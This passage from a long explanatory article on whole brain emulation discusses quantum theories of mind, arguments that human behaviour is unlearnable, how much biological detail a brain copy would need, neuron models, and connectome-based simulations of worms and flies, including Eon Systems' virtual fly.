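Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński disputed Tegmark's calculation in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*. They maintained that, with suitable revisions, it gives survival times that match the timescales of the relevant processes. Pinguelli Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, rejected parts of their reply and judged Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but thought that some other quantum theory of the brain could survive. The physicist Henry Stapp, who had such a theory, replied to Tegmark in a paper also titled *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). He explained that his theory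 relies on decoherence and does not treat the brain as a quantum computer.

Supporters of Orch OR now also cite experiments. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on purified tubulin, the protein in microtubules, and found that it fluoresced more efficiently when assembled into microtubules, which is consistent with a collective quantum effect called superradiance. The same year, Michael Wiest's laboratory at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and they took about 69 seconds longer on average to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The first experiment measured light from protein in solution, not from neurons. The second measured behaviour, and the drug could have delayed the anaesthetic's effect through ordinary chemistry. Neither experiment detected any of the three things Orch OR requires: a superposition in a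 living neuron, an influence of that superposition on the neuron's firing, and a result that no computer could calculate.

A less radical theory, in which microtubules perform ordinary quantum computing, would make emulation much harder without ruling it out. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain contains 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one quantum bit and all were linked, an ordinary computer would have to track about 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ values, which is physically impossible. Emulation would instead require a vast quantum computer and a way to scan quantum states. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation was very unlikely to need any of this, because they knew of no brain function that seemed to need a non-classical explanation.

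### An ingredient nobody has noticed

In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested a less specific gap. Robots and computer models of living things had turned out much less lifelike than their builders had hoped. Brooks considered ordinary explanations, such as badly chosen settings, excessive simplicity and too little computing power, but he also thought the models might lack something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined. The missing element could be an unknown property of biological molecules, or a mathematical idea that would change how scientists describe what they already observe. He did not mean a soul or a life force.

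Brooks's idea is hard to test because he does not say what the missing ingredient is. Every failed model is compatible with it, but also with his ordinary explanations, which nobody could rule out in 2001. Researchers could get stronger evidence from a small animal whose cells and connections they had measured thoroughly. If models of the individual cells passed every test, but the assembled model kept failing in a way that better measurements could not correct, a missing principle would become a serious explanation. A model that reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour and learning from known parts would count heavily against Brooks, at least for that animal. Nobody has yet produced either result.

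Biologists keep finding ingredients that earlier models left out. In 2008, researchers found that the roundworm *C. elegans* uses protons as a chemical signal in its defecation rhythm. Similarly, the discovery that dendrites release oxytocin solved the puzzle of the milk reflex. Both findings were surprising, but they fitted easily into existing chemistry. They are good evidence that lists of the brain's parts are incomplete, but weak evidence for anything as fundamental as Brooks had in mind.

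### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Human-level AI could also be possible in principle but take too long to find. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, but argues that no practical method could learn it from examples of human behaviour.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, below a given size, that satisfies

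Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. So the engineer only has to do slightly better than guessing, and she is allowed to fail most of the time. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists.

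The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers and must decide whether a short, efficient program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had a fast learning method, she could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance on new ones. This would solve an intractable problem quickly, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

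Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that D changes meaning halfway through the argument. At first it stands for human behaviour, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones whose answers are scrambled like a secret code. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew. Human behaviour is far more regular. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

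Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the same proof to other tasks. The proof would also show that no machine could learn to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which neural networks succeeded years ago, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Such networks work partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. A repaired proof would have to give a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and show that no learning method could suit it in the same way.

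This objection defeats the proof as it stands, but it does not show that human behaviour is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest still relied on the theorem in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* and called present AI systems "decoys". Even a repaired theorem would describe how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it would not by itself establish the level of ability at which learning must fail. It would also have little bearing on brain emulation, because someone copying a brain has measurements of its internal parts and does not have to infer the program from behaviour alone.

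### Chaos and noise

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that human-level AI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems involved. Much depends on whether an adequate model must predict exactly what a system will do or only produce realistic behavior. A weather model cannot predict the exact weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors grow until the forecast is useless, but it can still produce realistic storms and seasons.

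Brains are probably chaotic in this way, but they are also noisy. Synapses are unreliable, and some processes involve so few molecules that a chance encounter can decide whether a gene switches on. A person returned to exactly the same state would probably not do exactly the same things over the next hour. So Sandberg and Bostrom can accept a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise.

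A computer can easily supply the noise, either from a program that generates numbers that look random for as long as necessary or from a physical device that measures quantum events. This would fail only if the brain's apparent noise contained a hidden pattern that mattered for behaviour, and Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence of one.

Errors that always push in the same direction are more dangerous. Suppose a faulty rule strengthens a synapse by an extra 0.1% each time it is used, and nothing in the model corrects the excess. The error is too small to notice in a single spike, but after a thousand uses the synapse is about 2.7 times as strong as it should be. A copy could therefore pass every test lasting a few seconds and still become a different person within a week.

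## How much biological detail would a copy need?

An emulation can go wrong because a rule is faulty or because its builders left something out. They have to leave out a great deal, since no computer could track every molecule in a brain. Omitting detail is safe only if the brain has scale separation, which would let a coarser model behave correctly.

### Lasers, circuits and turbulence

Scale separation depends on a wide gap between the sizes or speeds at which things happen. A laser has such a gap because its atoms respond to light far faster than the pattern of the beam changes. The atoms settle almost at once into a state that matches the beam, so a few averages can represent them. A logic circuit has a gap by design, since its currents almost never fluctuate enough to turn a zero into a one.

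A turbulent river has no such gap between scales. Its eddies come in every size, from the width of the channel down to a few millimetres or less, and each exchanges energy with slightly larger and smaller ones. Engineers can replace the smallest eddies with a formula fitted to experiments and get useful averages, such as the drag on a hull, but the formula will not reproduce the eddies that a particular river will form. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that if the brain also lacks scale separation, models of particular phenomena might still be useful, but none would be an emulation.

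The only option left would be to model the smallest parts. A human brain contains roughly 10²⁶ atoms, and simulations of moving atoms usually advance about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at a time. Simulating one second of brain activity would therefore take about 10⁴¹ updates of single atoms. A supercomputer that made 10¹⁸ updates a second would need about three million billion years to finish.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where a brain model might be able to leave out finer detail. A simple rule for the strength of a synapse could replace its detailed chemistry. Ordinary rate equations for concentrations could replace the random collisions of single molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore individual neurons and track only minicolumns, which are small vertical groups of cells in the cortex.

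### Eleven levels

At the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap, John Fiala proposed a scale of possible models, which Sandberg and Bostrom adapted. From level 4 to level 10, each model includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Name | What the model tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in early AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
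| 3 | Analog network population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes |
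| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where protein complexes sit within the cell |
| 10 | Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

In an informal poll, the participants' consensus was that emulation would need a model somewhere from level 4 to level 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought some elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least until researchers understood the basics. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain, but thought a full account of how the brain computes would probably take level 6 or finer.

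The poll recorded the hunches of a small invited group, who had no working emulation to check them against. Their consensus also covers very different projects, since a level 4 model needs the strength and timing of each synapse, while a level 6 model also needs the concentrations of many chemicals in every part of every cell.

### Models of a single neuron

The simplest common model at level 4 is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage, V, which changes according to

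τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI.

Here, I is the incoming current, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and V_rest is the voltage the cell returns to without input. The time constant τ sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50, τ is 20 milliseconds and R is 100 megohms. A steady current of 0.3 nanoamperes makes RI equal to 30 millivolts, so the voltage climbs towards −40 along the curve V(t) = −70 + 30(1 − e^(−t/20)), with t in milliseconds. It reaches the threshold when e^(−t/20) = 1/3, which takes 20 × ln 3, or about 22 milliseconds. If the model then holds the voltage at −70 for 3 milliseconds before starting again, the neuron fires about 40 times a second. At half the current, the voltage levels off at −55, which is below the threshold, so the neuron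 never fires.

In this model the spike is a rule that the modeller added. In the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952, the spike arises from the behaviour of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L).

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The other three terms are currents of sodium, potassium and a general leak. Each g is the largest conductance that current can have, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The quantities m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each changes at a rate that depends on the voltage. The extra detail lets a researcher predict, for example, what a drug that blocks sodium channels will do. It also takes much more arithmetic, and working out a single spike with a hand-cranked calculator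 took eight hours.

A multi-compartment model divides the cell into short sections, each with its own voltage and channels, so it can represent where on the cell a signal arrives. In a simple cable, a voltage V₀ fades to V₀e^(−x/λ) over a distance x, where λ is typically 2 to 5 millimetres. If each section is one-twentieth as long as λ, neighbouring sections differ in voltage by about 5%, but heavily branched cells need sections of 10 micrometres or less. At roughly one section per synapse, a model of a human brain would need about 10¹⁵ sections.

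According to figures Sandberg and Bostrom take from the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, simulating an integrate-and-fire neuron for one millisecond takes about 5 arithmetic operations, and simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1,200. Dividing the neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations by another thousand to ten thousand. Izhikevich also devised a two-variable model that takes only 13 operations per millisecond and reproduces 21 features of real firing, compared with 19 for Hodgkin-Huxley. Its variables do not correspond to ion channels, but this may not matter if the spikes come at the right times.

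*Visual physiology of the layer 4 cortical circuit in silico* compares coarse and detailed neurons in a model of one layer of a mouse's visual cortex. Researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle built the model with 45,000 neurons, including 10,000 multi-compartment neurons at its centre. They then replaced these with integrate-and-fire neurons, kept every connection, and tuned the new network in the same way.

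The simplified network preserved the main trends, including average firing rates and the neurons' preference for patterns at particular angles, but it matched experiments less well in detail. In living mice, about 36% of the excitatory input to these cells comes from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. The share was 41% in the detailed model and 53% or 68% in the simplified versions, depending on how they represented synapses. A rhythm of about 20 cycles a second largely disappeared when synapses acted instantaneously and partly returned when their effects faded gradually.

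Errors in synapse strength did more damage. When the researchers assigned strengths at random among the excitatory neurons, the cells lost most of their preference for particular angles in both the detailed and simplified networks. Billeh and colleagues, in *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models*, also found similar distributions of firing rates in coarse and detailed models of the mouse's primary visual cortex. Integrate-and-fire neurons therefore seem nearly enough to reproduce coarse features of activity in this part of the brain. The Allen Institute researchers add that better tuning might have improved the simplified network's results.

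### Computing in the branches

The detailed neurons in the Allen Institute's comparison had active ion channels only in the cell body. Their dendrites, or input branches, were passive cables, so the comparison could not show whether a copy needs the computation that living dendrites perform. Some receptors and channels on a real dendrite open only when the local voltage is already raised, so inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a much larger effect than the same inputs scattered over the cell.

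Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complex a single neuron is. They trained artificial networks to reproduce, to the millisecond, the spikes of a detailed computer model of a large cell in layer 5 of the cortex. This took a network with five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors, which respond to both a transmitter and the local voltage, from the model, a much simpler network with one hidden layer was enough. *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain centre (ELSC), puts the full network at 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron.

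Much of that size came from the kind of network they had chosen. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same target with a design closer to a neuron's, in which about 20 memory variables fade at different rates and a small network combines the inputs. The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers, while the new design needed about 53,000, or 8,000 in a version that first added up neighbouring synapses, as a branch does. One variable, as in the integrate-and-fire model, is too few for this cell, but 20 can replace a far more detailed description, which is a small example of scale separation inside a neuron.

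Both studies copied a computer model rather than a living cell, so they could not have found any process that the model's builders had missed. Experiments on living cells have found surprises. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic spikes that are largest when the input is barely strong enough to trigger them and weaken as it grows. A branch with such spikes can respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, a calculation that a single standard artificial unit cannot do. Modellers can still represent these spikes as an extra current in a compartment. Dendrites therefore add variables of a known kind, though many of their values have not been measured. Researchers also do not know how many of these abilities the brain uses.

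It is also unclear how many compartments are enough. The models in *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks* reproduce many dendritic effects with only a few. But the simplification method in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, which preserves each synapse's effect on the cell body, averages away spikes confined to a short stretch of dendrite.

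### Signals outside the wiring

Neuromodulators are harder to include because there are so many. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom counted about 10 major transmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, many of them neuropeptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They expected researchers to discover about 50 more signalling chemicals by studying receptors for which no matching chemical was known.

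A model can represent a neuromodulator with familiar variables, namely its concentration at each place and its effect on the cells and synapses there. According to one simulation, receptors could detect a single release of dopamine up to 20 micrometres away, and the signal would halve every 100 milliseconds. But researchers have to work out these effects for each chemical and each type of cell. Zanichelli and colleagues report that sensors for use in living brains cover only a small fraction of the hundreds of known signals, and that most brain models still largely omit neuromodulation. Most of what is missing is measurements, but a model would also omit any signal that is still undiscovered, as the oxytocin release in the milk reflex once was.

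Gap junctions are much simpler. These channels join two cells directly, and the current through them is roughly the voltage difference multiplied by a conductance, so each junction adds one number to the model. They slow a simulation down because the joined cells affect each other continuously, not only when one spikes. They are also hard to see, because the membranes are only 2 nanometres apart, less than the 5-nanometre resolution that the Oxford workshop thought a scan would need.

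The brain's two main families of cells are neurons and glia. Some glia influence behaviour, although biologists long regarded them as support for the neurons. In 2019 Misha Ahrens's laboratory at Janelia put young zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. Neurons that release noradrenaline signalled the failed attempts, and calcium built up in glial cells called astrocytes. The astrocytes then activated neurons that made the fish stop swimming. When the researchers silenced the astrocytes, the fish were less likely to give up.

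In 2025 Thomas Papouin's laboratory at Washington University in St. Louis studied how noradrenaline weakens synapses in slices of mouse brain. Noradrenaline still weakened the synapses when the researchers removed its receptors from the neurons, but not when they removed the receptors from the astrocytes. The astrocytes respond to noradrenaline by releasing a chemical that becomes adenosine, which acts on the synapses. Ahrens's laboratory reported a similar pathway in zebrafish the same year.

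A model in which noradrenaline acted directly on synapses could have reproduced the average result in those slices despite having the wrong mechanism, and might have failed once the astrocytes' state changed. The missing variables, calcium and adenosine, were ordinary, but nobody could have written the correct rule before someone discovered the pathway. There are probably more such pathways to find. The computing should be manageable. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including glia would require at least ten times the storage but add less to the processing, because glial calcium signals change over seconds.

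Electric fields are the least worrying omission. When a neuron fires, some of its current passes through neighbouring cells and makes them slightly more or less likely to fire. Sandberg and Bostrom think this matters only in a few places, such as the olfactory system, because insulation and the fluid between cells weaken the effect elsewhere. If it mattered everywhere, a model could divide the brain into about 1.4 × 10¹² cubes, each 10 micrometres across, and calculate the field in each one using physics that is more than a century old. This would take some 10 terabytes of memory and about as much processing as a detailed model of every cell.

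How much detail builders can leave out also depends on how long the copy has to run. New neurons take more than a week to matter, so Sandberg and Bostrom would omit them from a copy meant to run for only a few days. Dendrites grow and retract over months, so a copy meant to run for years would have to include those changes.

### A machine without a designer

Going through the omissions one by one assumes that the brain has levels at which a modeller can stop. The writer Ari Schulman questioned this in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, an essay for The New Atlantis (2009). Engineers build computers in layers, and each layer has a complete explanation in its own terms, so someone can explain everything a web browser does without mentioning transistors. Nobody designed the brain, and Schulman argues that its layers are only our way of describing it. Changes in the brain alter the mind and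 changes in the mind alter the brain, so he calls the mind "a tangled hierarchy". If he is right, a copy would have to include every level of the brain that affects the mind or is affected by it.

Scale separation does not require a designer. One of Schulman's own examples of a physical system is a hot stone dropped into a cold pond. A physicist can use the stone's measured heat capacity and conductivity to predict how it cools, without tracking any molecules. Scale separation also allows lower levels to affect higher ones, as long as a summary of the effect is accurate enough. If a drug weakens a type of synapse, a model can represent the drug by lowering the number for that synapse type's strength.

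Schulman's stronger point is that a chip's designer can supply its specification, but researchers can only infer a neuron's specification by observation and can never be sure they have all of it. He gives the example of a copied processor that gets 99.9% of its operations right, which would soon fail on a program with billions of instructions.

Defenders of emulation reply that brains tolerate far more faults and disruption than processors do. Synapses often fail to transmit, and people remain recognisably themselves after a few drinks, though alcohol affects receptors throughout the brain. In Parkinson's disease, a large share of the dopamine-producing cells in one region have usually died before anyone notices symptoms. Some people whose brain activity stopped during near-drowning in cold water have recovered with their identity intact, which suggests that a copy could work without the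 exact pattern of activity at the moment of scanning.

These cases are good evidence that no single spike or synapse matters much in general, but weaker evidence that a modeller can leave out a whole kind of detail. About a tenth of a milligram of LSD, which acts on only some of the brain's receptors, can transform perception for hours. A living brain also compensates for damage. When some dopamine cells die, for instance, the survivors release more dopamine. A model that omits such adjustments might lose the tolerance for damage that seemed to justify omitting them.

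A model neuron can tolerate some changes in its ion channels but not others. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which different combinations of channel strengths gave a model neuron the same activity. But the working combinations formed narrow, isolated groups, so a modeller who set each strength only roughly right would probably miss them. In a later post for The New Atlantis, Schulman accepted that the brain might produce order from disorder at lower levels, but replied that nobody knows which details belong to the disorder and can safely be left out.

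The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks the answer matters little, because having to model parts smaller than neurons would delay emulation by only a decade or two. That estimate is plausible for a move from level 4 to level 6, if researchers can make the measurements, but not for a model of every atom.

Zanichelli and colleagues call the choice of variables "a strictly empirical question" and consider it unresolved. Their criteria for a minimal brain emulation include neurons with compartments, interacting neuromodulators, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds or less. These criteria define what they would count as an emulation, but experiments have not shown that each one is necessary. To find out which are, they propose collecting data on wiring, activity and chemistry from the same individual worms, fish and flies. If a model predicted such an animal's behaviour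 well, researchers could remove one kind of detail at a time and see when the predictions failed. No model of a whole animal is yet good enough for that test.

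## Can a brain's activity be worked out from its wiring?

Researchers can now measure a brain's wiring far more completely than anything else about it. If the wiring and a few general rules about neurons were enough to predict what a brain does, emulation would mostly require scanning. Experiments on worms, flies and mice have tested this idea, but there were reasons to doubt it long before such experiments were possible.

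In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing gave an example of how hard it can be to infer a machine's rules from its behavior. He had written a program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. He doubted that even a thousand years of observation would always reveal a machine's rules. A connectome provides information that Turing's observers lacked, because it shows how the parts connect, but it does not show how each part is set.

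In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder built a three-neuron model of one of the rhythms in a lobster's stomach. They simulated more than 20 million versions with essentially the same wiring but different settings for cell properties and synapse strengths. About a fifth produced a rhythm of the right general kind and the rest did something else, so the rhythm can't be worked out from the wiring alone. About 2% met every criterion that the researchers had taken from living lobsters. Within that 2%, the same synapse could be weak in one version and many times stronger in another, although the rhythms looked almost identical, so the settings can't be worked out from the rhythm either.

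Different settings can produce the same activity, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. This partly helps emulation, because a copy with some wrong settings might still behave correctly. But Marder's laboratory later found that crab stomach circuits with similar rhythms at normal temperatures broke down in different ways when they got too hot. A copied brain could likewise pass every ordinary test and then respond wrongly to a fever or a drug.

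### The worm

John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after years of tracing cells by hand through electron microscope images. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions between the worm's 302 neurons, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm.

The images did not show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, or how strongly. Also, the voltages of most worm neurons rise and fall smoothly instead of spiking, so the usual spiking models do not fit them. According to *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models with generalization capability for non-spiking neurons*, a 2022 study, most models of the worm combined accurate wiring with neurons that all had the same settings and did not behave like real worm neurons. Modellers had little choice,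 because nobody had measured the electrical properties of most of the cells.

The worm is hard to record even though it has few neurons. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can crawl. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own diameter every second, and its body twists into shapes that current software cannot follow. Schons therefore thinks critics are wrong to treat the lack of a worm emulation as evidence against brain emulation as a whole. Davy Deng, who is trying to build a digital worm brain at MIT, draws a narrower conclusion in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, which is that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information. Both conclusions can be right. Deng plans to collect the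 missing information by adding the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

The most direct test of the worm's wiring is Randi, Sharma and colleagues' *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). The researchers used light to activate one neuron at a time while recording calcium, a sign of activity, across the worm's head. For each pair of neurons, they noted whether a signal passed from one to the other, whether it excited or inhibited the second cell, how strong it was and how long it took. The atlas covers 23,433 pairs, about two-thirds of those possible among the 188 neurons in the head.

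These measurements differed from predictions based on anatomy. Part of the difference could come from the predictions, which had to assume a strength for each synapse. But some of the signals disappeared in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides. In normal worms these signals often passed between neurons with no direct connection, and some arrived in less than a second. This weakens the earlier argument that a model of fast behaviour can ignore chemicals that drift between cells. The argument may be stronger for larger brains, because the worm is only a millimetre long and its chemicals don't have far to travel.

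Since then, the best worm models have relied on recordings as well as wiring. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues in Beijing modelled 136 of the worm's neurons in detail and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Attached to a virtual body with 96 muscles, the model wriggled towards food. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, a 2025 study, fitted a model of the neurons that control crawling to recordings of the whole brain. The researchers then stimulated the model's neurons one by one to make a map they could compare with the atlas. Without input, the model settled into a state that favoured forward movement, as other researchers had found in the worm's network.

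*Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, published in September 2026, still describes how wiring supports the worm's behaviour as an open question. The groups of neurons in its model differed from the groups that exchange signals in the atlas. The model left out signalling outside the synapses, which is at least one ordinary explanation for the mismatch.

### Tasting sugar

Research on flies has produced much better results. An international team completed the connectome of an adult female fly's brain in 2024, and Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned it into a running model of 127,400 neurons that all follow the same integrate-and-fire rule. Software predicted from the images which transmitter each neuron releases, and so whether it excites or inhibits other cells. The strength of a connection is its number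 of synapses multiplied by 0.275 millivolts. This constant was the only number the researchers adjusted. A resting neuron in the model fires if spikes reach it through roughly 160 excitatory synapses at once, or through fewer synapses if the spikes repeat in quick succession.

The model brain is silent until someone activates part of it. When the researchers made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, activity spread in every run to MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

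They then activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to move. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 95% of the time, compared with 87% for a rule that always predicted no movement. That rule would have missed all 14 types that caused movement, 10 of which the model correctly predicted. Across all 164 predictions they tested, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106 types, most of which did not move the proboscis, the figure was 84%.

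Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. Someone reading the map would expect both groups to activate it. The model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, but nobody has tested this explanation in a fly. The model also predicted that a little-understood class of taste neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to salt, but the experiments supported the model.

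The researchers could identify the causes of most of the failures. A cell type called Phantom appears to help the fly feed by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. In the model every neuron is silent at rest, so Phantom had nothing to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, is essential for feeding in living flies but had no role in the model. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the cell had been silenced. Usnea probably communicates through a peptide, and the map does not show peptides.

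These were coarse tests of short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. Most checked whether a neuron fires or whether it matters to a behaviour, not exactly when it fires. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. The model also leaves out hunger and thirst, both of which change how a real fly responds to the same drop of sugar. Even so, the study is the best evidence so far that wiring alone can predict a good deal of what a brain does.

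### Seeing movement

A fly's visual system has to compare what it sees now with what it saw a moment ago, so the timing of its neurons matters. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 64 types of neuron that help a fly detect movement. The model had 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The researchers assumed that all neurons of one type share the same settings, which left 734 unknown numbers: how quickly each type responds, its resting voltage, and the strength of one synapse between each pair of types.

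Nobody had measured these numbers, so the researchers estimated them by training the model. They showed it video clips and used deep learning to adjust the unknown numbers until another small network could determine the direction of movement from the model's activity. They didn't use any recordings from flies in the training. They trained 50 versions and compared the best ones with 26 earlier studies of living flies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 neuron types responds more strongly to increases or decreases in light. The models also identified T4 and T5, the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of movement.

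The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. With the right wiring but random settings, the models still predicted which neurons prefer brighter or darker light, but predicted poorly which direction of movement each neuron prefers. Training without detailed wiring also failed. For this circuit, the connectome was necessary but not sufficient, and knowing what the circuit is for supplied much of the missing information.

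Even with both ingredients, the answer was sometimes ambiguous. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward movement in living flies. Some trained models reproduced this, but in others T4c responded to downward movement or had no preferred direction. These groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 on the video task, so performance barely distinguished them. Keeping only the models with the correct T4c response also gave correct responses for two of the neuron types that feed into it.

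In a further test on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, the researchers treated the wiring as known but the connection strengths as unknown. When each neuron connected to only 10% of the neurons it could have reached, trained copies matched the original's activity with a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the copies also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. The result for sparse networks is encouraging because real brains are sparsely wired.

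This method is weak for emulation because it requires knowing what the circuit does. Sandberg and Bostrom expected emulation to need only a little understanding of the brain as a whole, but here researchers had to understand enough to choose a training task. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist who spoke to the McGovern Institute, thinks the fly studies are promising but doubts that anyone yet knows whether the approach will extend to a whole brain, because researchers do not know what most of its circuits do.

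### Eon's virtual fly

On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems, announced online that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself and begins to eat, next to a display of flickering neurons. Two days later, the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the virtual fly worked.

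| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brain | The model by Shiu and colleagues, built from the connectome |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, which had little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, an existing physical model with 87 joints |
| Link from the senses to the brain | Eon's choice of which neurons to activate, and how strongly |
| Link from the brain to the body | A few neurons that Eon chose to stand for commands such as "turn" and "groom" |
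| Leg movements | Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning | None |

Every 15 milliseconds the program passes signals between the brain and the body. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antenna, the activity spreads through the brain model to a neuron associated with grooming, and a controller then moves the legs. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into movement, but the virtual fly has none of them. A living fly's brain sends those commands down through more than a thousand neurons, and Eon used only a handful. The company compares these to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which an observer can predict a lot about the car without a model of its engine.

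The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the controllers can already make the body walk and groom. A script with three rules (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. The connectome may well do something useful in the program, but nobody could tell that from watching the fly.

Andregg's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, credits the virtual fly with "91% behavior accuracy" and attributes the neuron model to Shiu's earlier work. The figure matches the share of that work's 164 predictions that agreed with experiment. Those predictions came from a brain model with no body, and nearly two-thirds of them belonged to a test of 106 neuron types. The experiments did not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour resembles a real fly's, and Eon's technical account reports no such comparison. Another announcement,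 which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi-behavior brain upload*, puts the brain model's accuracy at predicting motor behaviour at 95%, which matches the result for the 106 neuron types alone.

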